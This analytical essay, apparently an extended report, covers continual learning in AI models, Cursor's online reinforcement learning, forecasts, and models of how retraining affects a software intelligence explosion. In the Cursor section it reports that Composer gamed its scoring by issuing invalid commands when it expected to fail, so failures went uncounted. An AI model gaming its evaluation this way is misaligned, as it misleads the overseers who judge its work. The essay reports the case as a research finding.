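Dong and colleagues' Online Experiential Learning also starts with text that the model writes for itself, but here the model draws on its experience in use. In each round, the model first reads records of its past attempts one at a time and adds any general lesson to a growing list. The developer then trains the model to behave as if it could see the list, even when it can't.

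The second stage uses two versions of the same model. The teacher is a frozen copy that sees the lessons. The student sees only the task. The student writes a response, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

L = average over tokens of D(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match. In the invoice example, the teacher would have a note that the firm puts the day first, so it would give a high probability to reading 03/04/2026 as 3 April. The student would gradually learn to do the same without the note. The developer then deploys the student, collects records of its work, and begins another round.

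This method avoids two of the obstacles. It needs no numerical reward, because the teacher's probabilities guide the student on every token. It also needs no access to the customer's systems, because the student only has to write its next response to situations that have already occurred.

Dong and colleagues tested it on versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. Without being given the rules, the models played Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. Performance on 128 unseen maps improved from round to round, and the trained model did better than it had when it only read the lessons. In Frozen Lake, responses had shrunk to about 70% of their original length by the third round, so the model also used less computation.

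Dong and colleagues checked for forgetting somewhat more broadly than *CLaaS* did. They tested the models on IF-Eval, which measures instruction following and is unrelated to the games. Their method preserved performance on it better than an alternative that trained the student on responses it had not written. This is probably because training a model on its own responses requires smaller changes, since the model was already likely to produce them.

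These results come from two small games and are still a long way from everyday work. Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, which is a lot of practice for such simple puzzles. Training required no numerical reward, but the games gave explicit feedback on whether a move was illegal, led to a hole or reached the goal. That is much clearer than the feedback an accountant gets when a client leaves without explanation. The gains do last, because they are in the weights.

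Weights can also store new facts. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a test called ParallelEvents, set in a fictional world with elections, disasters and sporting events between 2030 and 2035. Because the events are invented, a model can't have seen the answers in its original training. In their method, Synapse, the researchers use a second language model to write news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers about these events, then train the first model on this material.

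With Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. Gemma 3 reached 79.07%, compared with 53.73%. The advantage was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models were sometimes worse than an ordinary database search at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. Synapse is a way for developers to update a model's knowledge, since people still choose the facts and run the training.

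### Products that learn from their users

Commercial products have a great advantage over these experiments because many more people use them. Cursor first applied live learning to Tab, a feature that predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion they can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, says the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion it shows produces clear feedback, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

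Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. On average, a suggestion earns 0.15 when that chance is 40% and loses 0.15 when it is 10%.

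The basic training formula is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. *CLaaS* saves old records because it has few, but Cursor has much less need to because it gets so many new ones.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

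0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Almost all of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. This helps someone trying to concentrate, but the system may have improved more at withholding suggestions than at writing code.

Composer does longer and more varied work, so its reward is harder to define. It uses commands to read files and run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Besides asking questions to avoid risky edits, Composer learned to exploit the scoring by issuing an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as bad examples. Jackson and colleagues say such tricks are a greater risk in live training but also harder to hide, because real users notice when the work doesn't get done.

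Ordinary training has improved Composer more than live training, which had modest results. Cursor had already built a live-learning system, but it still depended on a conventional training run for Composer 2.5, a major new version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor trained the model on a large body of code and then in simulated programming environments, with rewards for brevity and elegance as well as success.

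Other firms sell tools for this kind of learning. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, recently raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. A customer chooses an open model and connects Trajectory's platform to its software, and the platform automatically retrains the model using data on the quality of its work. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Competitors include Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which offers a platform called Tinker.

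Investment on this scale shows that businesses want models that improve with use, but not how much such models improve. Jiang and colleagues reviewed more than 20 specialised industrial models and found that companies rarely had a standard, reusable process for updating them. Customers of such platforms also tend to want a model that does one job better, which is much easier than improving it in general.

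### The forecasts for 2026

In June 2025, Patel argued that continual learning would remain a major bottleneck for several years. Some people at the leading laboratories expected faster progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

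Liu's standard for human-level learning is a useful test of Douglas's prediction. It requires a system to collect its own training data from unfamiliar experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting old memories. None of the systems above does all of this. *Chain-of-Experience* improves performance in several subjects but keeps nothing afterwards. *CLaaS*, Online Experiential Learning and the latent memories keep what they learn, but researchers have shown this only for one kind of attack, two games and mathematics problems. Cursor's models have learned from very many real users, but only about programming, and its engineers decide what counts as good work.

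With about a month of 2026 left, the published evidence therefore falls well short of what Douglas predicted. Patel still described continual learning as a future development in an essay published after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. A large laboratory could have a more advanced system that it has not described publicly. Amodei's claim is harder to judge because he set no date, but the quick gains from simple methods in small models give it some support.

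Learning may also not have to be "solved" to be useful in practice. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that larger systems with more context will eventually behave as if they could learn, without a special method for learning. Such a system would still have to reread its notes at the start of every job, but it could keep them when its developer replaced the model.

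## Would learning from deployment bring a sudden gain or a gradual one?

At the end of 2026, the systems that learn from use improve modestly and in narrow fields. That doesn't settle what would happen if one learned as well as a good employee, because an AI system, unlike an employee, can run as thousands of copies and, with pooling, give each copy what all the others have learned.

### Every job at once

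Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, bases a forecast on this advantage. He argues that if copies of one model worked throughout the economy, each learning its job as a person would, and the copies merged what they learned, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. It might soon become superintelligent in practice without better algorithms or building a successor. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

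A deployed system could learn quickly because its many copies would gather experience at the same time. An accountant, for example, works about 2,000 hours a year. A thousand copies doing accounts around the clock would work 8.76 million hours a year, or 4,380 working years. Even if 99% of that repeated what another copy had already seen, the system would gain about 44 years of new experience each year, roughly a whole career's worth, in accountancy alone.

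Patel nevertheless expects plenty of warning. Laboratories have strong reasons to release any advance quickly, so the public should see a broken early version of continual learning before a system that learns like a person. He gave even odds that AI would be able to pick up any white-collar job as easily as a human by 2032.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that continual learning will probably develop the way in-context learning has. GPT-3 showed that models could learn from examples in a prompt, but developers are still improving that ability years later. He thought laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Composer looks a lot like the early version he expected.

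Small steps can still come in quick succession. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* collects several replies to Patel's first essay. One is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI programmers to speed up research so much that advances that seem likely in 2032 will arrive years sooner. In his scenario, the developer adds a training run on recent work every week, then every day, and within months replaces this clumsy method with a better one. Each step is small, but together they would be a jump compared with the earlier rate of progress.

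### Is learning the last missing part?

Learning from deployment could bring a sudden gain because today's models may already have nearly everything else. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that they have two superhuman forms of memory, the knowledge in their weights and a context window that holds hundreds of pages, but no pathway between them. If recent techniques for learning in the weights scale up and no other major obstacle emerges, artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, may be closer than most people expect. Patel also predicts a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once continual learning is solved. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in one of the replies that the limitation could remain until somebody finds a "magic trick". He gives the reinforcement learning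 behind reasoning models as an example of such a trick.

OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, was about 16 months ahead of the earlier trend, which gives a rough idea of how much one new technique can add. Another technique of equal importance would bring a clear jump, but one far short of superintelligence in a single release.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to think that this trick could matter much more. He estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, while the largest training runs will soon use 10²⁷:

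10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If a model learned as much from each example as the best humans do, and used the same amount of computation as a brain, one training run could include about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks this would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately, but he doesn't expect it to happen. He thinks AI systems will probably make up for inefficient learning with far more data and computation, and will automate AI research before they match the best humans at learning on the job. Efficient learning might also need a great deal of computation per example, which would slow progress.

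Other researchers think that much more than learning is missing. Andrej Karpathy, who also co-founded OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that AI agents lacked continual learning and sufficient intelligence, and were poor at handling images and sound and at using computers. He estimated that fixing these problems would take about a decade. Models have since become much better at using computers. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: continual learning, hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Even Patel expects that by 2030 laboratories will have made significant progress on continual learning but will not have automated all knowledge work, because something else will still be missing.

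The size of a jump depends a lot on how many parts are missing. In the earlier example of a job with six components, fixing the only weak one raised the success rate from 3% to 53%. If two components are just 5% reliable, the job succeeds 0.16% of the time, and fixing one raises this only to 3%. Both fixes improve the success rate 18-fold, but after the second, the system still fails too often for anyone to give it the job.

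Even if learning is the last missing part, a system that gains the ability to learn still needs time to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that each week a system picks up 100 useful lessons and forgets 1% of its stock. The stock levels off at 10,000 lessons, where the system forgets as many as it gains. A breakthrough then cuts forgetting to 0.1% a week, which raises the ceiling tenfold, to 100,000. After a year, however, the system has only about 14,600 lessons, less than 50% more than it had before the breakthrough. The gain would come faster if the system also learned more each week, or if the company had years of stored records to train on.

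### A fast learner on its first day

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, defines superintelligence by how well a system learns. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he complained that the term AGI and pretraining had together led people to wrongly picture a finished mind that can do every job on the day it is released. He said humans don't meet that standard, because they lack an enormous amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines producing a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who doesn't know very much and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

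Such a system could be a breakthrough without looking like one at release. Suppose a frozen model always handles 80% of a firm's accounts correctly. The new learner handles 60% at first, but halves its error rate every month. It matches the frozen model after one month and reaches 97.5% after four. A test on the day of release would show only that it was worse. Epoch's index mostly measures what a model can do when it comes out, so it could miss a system like this until a later version included what it had learned. A better test would measure how much a model improves over, say, its first 100 hours on an unfamiliar job.

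When Patel asked whether broad deployment would lead to an intelligence explosion, Sutskever said very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict. He thought employers would have a strong incentive to use such efficient workers, but the world is big and parts of it move at different speeds. Countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He also said that any plan would involve gradual release, even a plan to build superintelligence directly without selling weaker products first. He expects a system that learns as well as people do, and later surpasses them, in five to 20 years.

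They disagreed about what the first company with such a learner would do. Patel argued that it could assign a copy to every job in the economy. Sutskever accepted the argument as valid but said he had a strong intuition that competition would lead to specialisation. One company would use a huge amount of computation and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, and its rivals would choose to master something else rather than repeat the effort. Progress would then come one field at a time. He didn't explain why the leader couldn't master all the fields at once, so specialisation is a weaker reason to expect gradual progress than the limits on learning itself.

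### The thousandth copy and the millionth

By December 2025, Patel had become more doubtful about what extra copies would add. He expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies, which can be written as

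error rate = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of copies, and A and α are constants. Nobody has measured α for learning from deployment, so any value is only an illustration. If α is 0.1, going from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 multiplies the error rate by 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5. The 999,000 additional copies only halve the errors. The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| α | Errors left after going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 copies | Increase in copies needed to halve errors |
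|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | About 1,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 13% | About 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4-fold |

At the lowest of these values, pooling would not produce an explosion unless something else also improved. Even if the number of copies grew tenfold every year, the error rate would fall by only 21% a year.

But many jobs have a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a certain tax problem turns up once in 100,000 sets of accounts. An accountant who handles 500 a year for 40 years will see 20,000 and will probably never come across it. A thousand copies of an AI system working at the same pace would see it about five times a year, and a million would see it 5,000 times. If there are thousands of such problems, copies added later would still have plenty to learn.

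But a long tail also makes learning slow. Suppose the kth most common kind of case has a frequency proportional to 1/kˢ, where s is greater than 1. After n cases, the share of the work that involves a new kind of case falls roughly as n^(−α), where α = 1 − 1/s. The exponent α is 0.5 when s is 2 and common cases dominate, but only 0.1 when s is 1.11 and the tail is very long. So each extra copy helps least in the jobs where the millionth copy still learns something new.

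Reducing rare failures could still produce a sudden jump in the value of the work. If an AI accountant fails on one set of accounts in 100, a person probably has to check all of them. Once the failure rate falls to one in 10,000, the firm might stop checking and rely on insurance, and its wage bill would drop suddenly.

### Fitting into a job or gaining a new skill

Learning to fit into a firm may be much easier than learning to do something no model could do before, and these examples don't account for that possible difference. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, bases this distinction on how developers train models today. Pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability. Reinforcement learning can give it deep and even creative ability, but only in narrow skills that the developer has chosen in advance.

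Early continual learning might add only shallow knowledge, such as familiarity with a firm's clients, software and house style. This could bring a jump in usefulness and displace many more workers, but the model would not necessarily get better at the hardest problems, so its scores on difficult tests might hardly change. Nesov therefore thinks continual learning could alert the public to the power of AI before AI becomes much more dangerous. That would change if a system could apply reinforcement learning to itself and choose which skills to add.

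The distinction may be less sharp in practice. A model that remembers what it did last week can take on longer projects, which is a gain in ability by most measures. Greenblatt also disputes Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He thinks people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. Current AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree, and AI is improving at both. If he is right, there may be no clear line between shallow adaptation and deeper skill. The experiments so far fit either view. *CLaaS* used reinforcement learning to teach a model real skill at resisting one kind of attack, but this worked only because a checker scored every attempt.

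### What frozen models can already do

The value that continual learning would add also depends on how much firms can get from models without it. In June 2025, Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, but he rated the results five out of ten and still hired people for the work. A model often became useful partway through a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended.

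Zvi replies that models no better than those of mid-2025 would transform the economy even without continual learning, because firms would gradually rearrange their work around what the models do well. He thinks Patel could solve much of his problem by starting each session with well-chosen examples. A comment in the code could record the reason for an improvement that a programming model might otherwise forget and undo. He also rejects the saxophone analogy, since notes for an AI can run to millions of words and include working programs. He says that with enough effort he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, argues similarly that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology.

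Zvi adds that the comparison with employees is unfair, because employers invest far more in people. A new employee may not be profitable for years, and an American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and years of residency. Few firms have spent anything comparable on adapting a model to one job. Greenblatt agrees with Patel that mass automation needs further progress, but he thinks most useful tasks have a bottleneck other than learning on the job. When he was writing, AI agents did worse at programming than humans given three hours, which is too little time to learn much on the job.

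The people most impressed by current models should expect a smaller jump from continual learning, at least in its economic effects. If Zvi is right, firms will get much of the value from frozen models, and continual learning will add less when it arrives. If Patel is right, each new generation has more ability that firms can't use, so the gain will be larger when continual learning lets them use it.

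### When the leader learns from its customers

Competition could affect how sudden the gains are. In December 2025, Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of its rivals, because they would learn how the feature worked by using it, then copy and improve it. Companies had predicted that earlier advantages, such as data from chat users, would create such a lead, but competition had only become fiercer.

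By August 2026, he was predicting that continual learning would help the leader stay ahead. He expected the company with the best model to attract more users with more complicated work, whose feedback would improve the model further. The two predictions can be reconciled, because a rival can copy a method of learning but not what the leader's model has learned from its customers.

Whether this loop sustains itself depends on the same diminishing returns as before. If α is 0.1, a company with ten times as much use as its nearest rival makes 21% fewer errors, other things being equal. Doubling its use cuts errors by only 7%, and that improvement would have to double its use again to keep the loop going. If the improvement attracts only 20% more use, each round of growth is smaller than the last and the advantage levels off. If α is 0.5, doubling use cuts errors by 29%, so runaway growth is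 easier to imagine, though it would still end when the leader had most of the market.

Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for months before the public got a comparable model. With continual learning, a company that waited that long would give up months of experience, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could overtake it by releasing earlier. Customers might see one unusually large jump as a company shortened its delay, then smaller and more frequent ones. Companies may still hold back a model they consider dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

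Customers may also find it harder to switch suppliers. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Once a model has learned a firm's work, Patel says, switching will be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. A new model could then score much higher than the old one on public tests but be no better at the firm's work at first. Rivals would need larger improvements to win customers, and firms that kept their supplier would see fewer of the reported jumps in their own work.

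Patel predicts that AI companies may offer discounts to customers who let them train on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from customers who refuse. A change in those terms could suddenly increase the supply of data, but the effect on errors might be small. If the share of sessions available for training rose from 10% to 50%, errors would fall by 15%, assuming α is 0.1.

Pooling what many copies of a model learn could produce a larger step. Patel acknowledges that merging the lessons of separately trained copies may be harder than updating each copy for its own user, so each firm's copy may first get better at that firm's work, without any change in the public model's scores. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might eventually pass what they had learned to a central model in batches. Daily batches would lead to fairly smooth improvement,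 but a first merger after years of separate learning could bring a jump.

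## How much does retraining slow self-accelerating AI progress?

AI progress could accelerate itself if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research faster. Retraining would slow this loop, since training a leading model took about three months in 2025. How much it would slow the loop depends mainly on whether training runs can get shorter as research gets faster.

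### More researchers on the same chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson suppose that AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. Software here means everything except the chips, including network designs, training methods, data and the programs around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements. If this feedback makes progress keep getting faster, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

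Diminishing returns push the other way. Eth and Davidson illustrate the contest with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month, where the first two papers make AI twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each lasts three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them would fit into eight months:

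2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8

The general version uses r, the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3 instead, the first five doublings take roughly 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

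Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in a field's workforce with the improvement in its algorithms. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson think the present value for AI is between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out many gains in capability. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a software intelligence explosion, since past researchers had ever more chips for their experiments. That range includes the threshold, so we can't determine from the historical data whether the loop would accelerate.

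### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns this into a simulation. It begins when 30 AI systems, each as able as a human researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, replace every researcher at an AI company. After each doubling of software, the time needed for the next one changes according to

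next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The new term, p, measures how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. Its middle value is only 0.3, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the chips. The middle value of r is 1.2 at the start, and r falls to zero as software approaches its limits. Forethought estimates that those limits are six to 16 years of progress away at recent rates.

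The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will. That progress includes gains from extra chips, which Forethought assumes made up half of the recent total. Software alone would therefore have to make six years of software progress in one year to reach the three-year mark, and 20 years of software progress to reach the ten-year mark.

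These results depend mostly on how fast the loop starts. Forethought assumes that automation at first makes software progress between two and 32 times faster, with every doubling in that range equally likely. The starting speedup therefore exceeds six 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time. So the one-year results are almost the same as if progress had stayed at its starting speed. Acceleration matters more over short periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress in four months, about twice the chance that the starting speed alone would give. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact figures.

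### The doubling spent on shorter training

Davidson had dealt with retraining a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His derivation starts from N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. In the simulation's terms,

N = 1 / (p(1 − 1/r))

With p at 0.3 and r at 2.5, N is 5.6, which Davidson rounds to five. This value of r is a little high. Forethought describes 2.5 as close to its median for cases where progress accelerates, but the middle of the part of its range above 1 is about 1.9, which would make N about seven.

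Now suppose that a new generation takes nine months of research and then three months of training. After N doublings of software, the research takes four and a half months. Training still takes three, because the developer has used every gain to train a more capable model with the same computation, so the cycle has shrunk from 12 months to seven and a half. To get it down to six, the developer needs one more doubling of training efficiency, which it uses to train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after N + 1 doublings of software.

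The delay this causes depends on N. The last column of the table adds up the shrinking doubling times, starting from the same first doubling with and without retraining.

| N without retraining | N with retraining | Extra doublings | Extra time to reach a given pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 71% |

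On these assumptions, retraining can't stop an acceleration that would otherwise happen. It slows gradual accelerations slightly and very rapid ones a lot. The bottom row is a limiting case rather than a forecast, since even the most extreme values in Forethought's simulation give an N of about 2.3.

When Forethought added retraining to the simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year was 57%, compared with 56% without it. The chance of ten years' progress rose from 17% to 19%. Retraining can raise these chances because the rule works in both directions. If progress starts to slow, a developer can let its training runs get longer again and use the efficiency gains to increase capability, which softens the slowdown. Progress slows from the start in about 40% of the simulated cases. The starting speed, which largely determines the one-year results, already allows for training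 time.

### A sudden start after a 100-day run

Retraining has a much larger effect in Davidson's spreadsheet model. In the model's scenario, a developer has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOPs, and the resulting AI can do all AI research. The developer puts half of its chips into research and uses the other half to keep training the same system.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. With half the chips on research, the total research done so far doubles in about 60 days, and by then each FLOP of training is worth four of the original ones. Those 60 days add only 3 × 10²⁸ ordinary FLOPs, worth about 6 × 10²⁸ effective ones, which raises the system's total from 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹. The total grows slowly at first because the original 100 days of training make up most of it. It reaches 2.5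 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200, which is 13 times the starting total.

Those totals come from the table in Davidson's note. The note's text gives larger gains, of over threefold after 100 days and 100-fold after 200. The table seems more reliable because its first figure follows directly from the set-up.

In the version without retraining, all the chips do research and each improvement takes effect immediately. The next table shows how many months software takes to "go to infinity" in each version.

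| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The model puts no limit on improvement, so infinitely many ever-shorter doublings fit before a fixed date. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, but the date is still a useful estimate of when the explosion would end, because the last doublings take almost no time. If N is 3 and there is no retraining, the first 15 doublings take about 97% of the time before that date, so a ceiling some 33,000 times above the starting point would end the explosion only slightly earlier.

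The table shows a slowdown of more than threefold, while the derivation gives about 20%. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of the first training run. The derivation assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so the runs would already be short by the time AI does all the research. In the spreadsheet, the first run still takes 100 days, even though software progress is already about ten times faster than in 2025. Starting with a 30-day run removes much of the difference.

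Splitting the chips probably slows progress too. Davidson's description implies that research on half the chips goes half as fast, which by itself would turn five months into ten and eight months into 16, the same as the results for a 30-day first run. If that reading is right, splitting the chips accounts for most of the slowdown when the first run is short, and a 100-day run adds another 60% to 80%.

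Retraining would therefore slow progress most if AI took over research suddenly, because gradual automation would give developers time and reason to shorten training runs first. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

### What a developer could gain by removing the delay

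Some improvements need no training run. A developer can change a model's instructions, give it better tools or store its weights less precisely so that it runs faster, and every copy benefits the same day. Other improvements require changing the weights, either by continuing to train the existing system or by training a new one. Ege Erdil has built a version of Davidson's spreadsheet in which each new model has to be trained from scratch.

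Retraining from scratch is slow at first. On day 60 of Davidson's scenario, the developer could start a new run on half its chips, using methods four times as efficient as the original ones. That run would take 50 days to match the original model and 80 days to match what the continuously trained system had reached by day 60. Once methods are 40 times as efficient, matching the original takes only five days. The advantage of keeping the old weights therefore shrinks as algorithms improve, much as Pope argued when he compared AI training with evolution.

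Continual learning would spare a developer those restarts, but the system would still use chips for training, as it does in Davidson's continuous version, and it would still need time to absorb each new method. Only improvements that work without training avoid both the chip use and the delay.

The spreadsheet therefore gives a rough limit on how much a developer that already trains continuously could gain if every improvement took effect at once. After a 100-day first run, the explosion would take about a third as long, for example five months instead of 16. After a 30-day run, it would take about half as long. If developers had gradually shortened their runs beforehand, they would save closer to a sixth of the time. A developer that had to start from scratch each time would gain more, but part of that gain would come from keeping its old weights.

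A threefold saving would matter a lot to a government trying to respond, since 11 extra months is long enough to pass a law or test a safeguard. But a factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates at all.

Developers already avoid many full retraining runs, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single post-training technique often improved performance on particular kinds of task as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. This suggests that assuming a 100-day wait for every improvement is too pessimistic.

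However, gains on a fixed base model may run out. Post-training is also taking longer and becoming more important to a model's abilities, so it can cause delays too.

### How short can a training run get?

Under Davidson's rule, the length of a training run must halve every time the pace of progress doubles. After five doublings, a 100-day run would have to take about three days. Davidson assumes that developers can spread training across enough chips to do this, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

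Training is hard to speed up because each update to the weights starts from the result of the last. Suppose a run takes 100 days and makes a million updates, one every 8.64 seconds. More chips or faster algorithms can shorten each update, but if none can take less than a second, the run will take at least 11.6 days unless it also needs fewer updates. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a similar problem. If the model needs 100 consecutive rounds of practice on an eight-hour job, the practice takes 33 days, however many copies work in parallel.

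Davidson's derivation also treats research and training as separate steps, which overstates how much retraining slows progress. In practice, researchers keep working while the next model trains, so less time is lost, but the new model is out of date when it arrives. If algorithms become twice as efficient every month, as in the spreadsheet, a model that trains for 100 days uses methods about a tenth as efficient as the best ones known by the time it is finished. After a 30-day run, they are about half as efficient.

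The most direct challenge to the mathematics is Ord's argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, although each trip round the feedback loop takes a definite amount of time, which he calls the generation time. Progress can go to infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many trips fit in before it. If the generation time starts at 100 days and halves with every trip (100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on), infinitely many trips take 200 days in total. If it shrinks as 100 divided by the trip number (100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on), the total is infinite. If the generation time stops shrinking, there is no such date, however large each improvement is.

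Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, so an explosion would probably accelerate at first, then settle into fast exponential growth before levelling off. Suppose successive generations take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, then ten days each. The generations stop getting shorter after about six months, but there are still 36 a year. If each one improves the system by 50%, a year at this pace improves it about two million-fold. Ord similarly points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human research into each year.

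Ord also points out that most of these models measure AI's efficiency rather than its intelligence. An infinite value in Davidson's spreadsheet would mean unlimited cheap AI labour of a certain kind, which might still do badly in fields where work can't be scored reliably. Since the outcome depends on how returns change over the whole course of an explosion, estimates of r from a few years of data can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Ord suggests that regulators could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

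Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts a fixed delay into the equations directly. His version of the threshold is a number R, the extra research productivity that an improvement creates, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements build on one another if R is above 1, whatever the delay. But the delay limits how fast they can build up. However fast research becomes, the effect of an improvement can't double in less than

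delay × ln 2 / ln R

If R is 2 and a successor takes six months to arrive, that minimum is six months. If R is 1.2, it is almost two years. Cutting the delay to one month makes both minimums six times shorter. This effect is much stronger than Davidson's 20% because Burtsev holds the delay fixed, while Davidson lets it shrink along with everything else. The value of removing the delay therefore depends on how much developers could have shortened it anyway.

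A fixed delay doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Burtsev simulated the passage from AGI to superintelligence, defined as two points on an abstract scale of capability, with a constant half-year delay. The passage took 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years with feedback that was briefly strong enough to sustain itself, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Because the fastest passage was shorter than the delay, it was driven by improvements made in the half-year before it began. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate what the model can do, and no one has yet measured which are realistic.

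### If something else is slower

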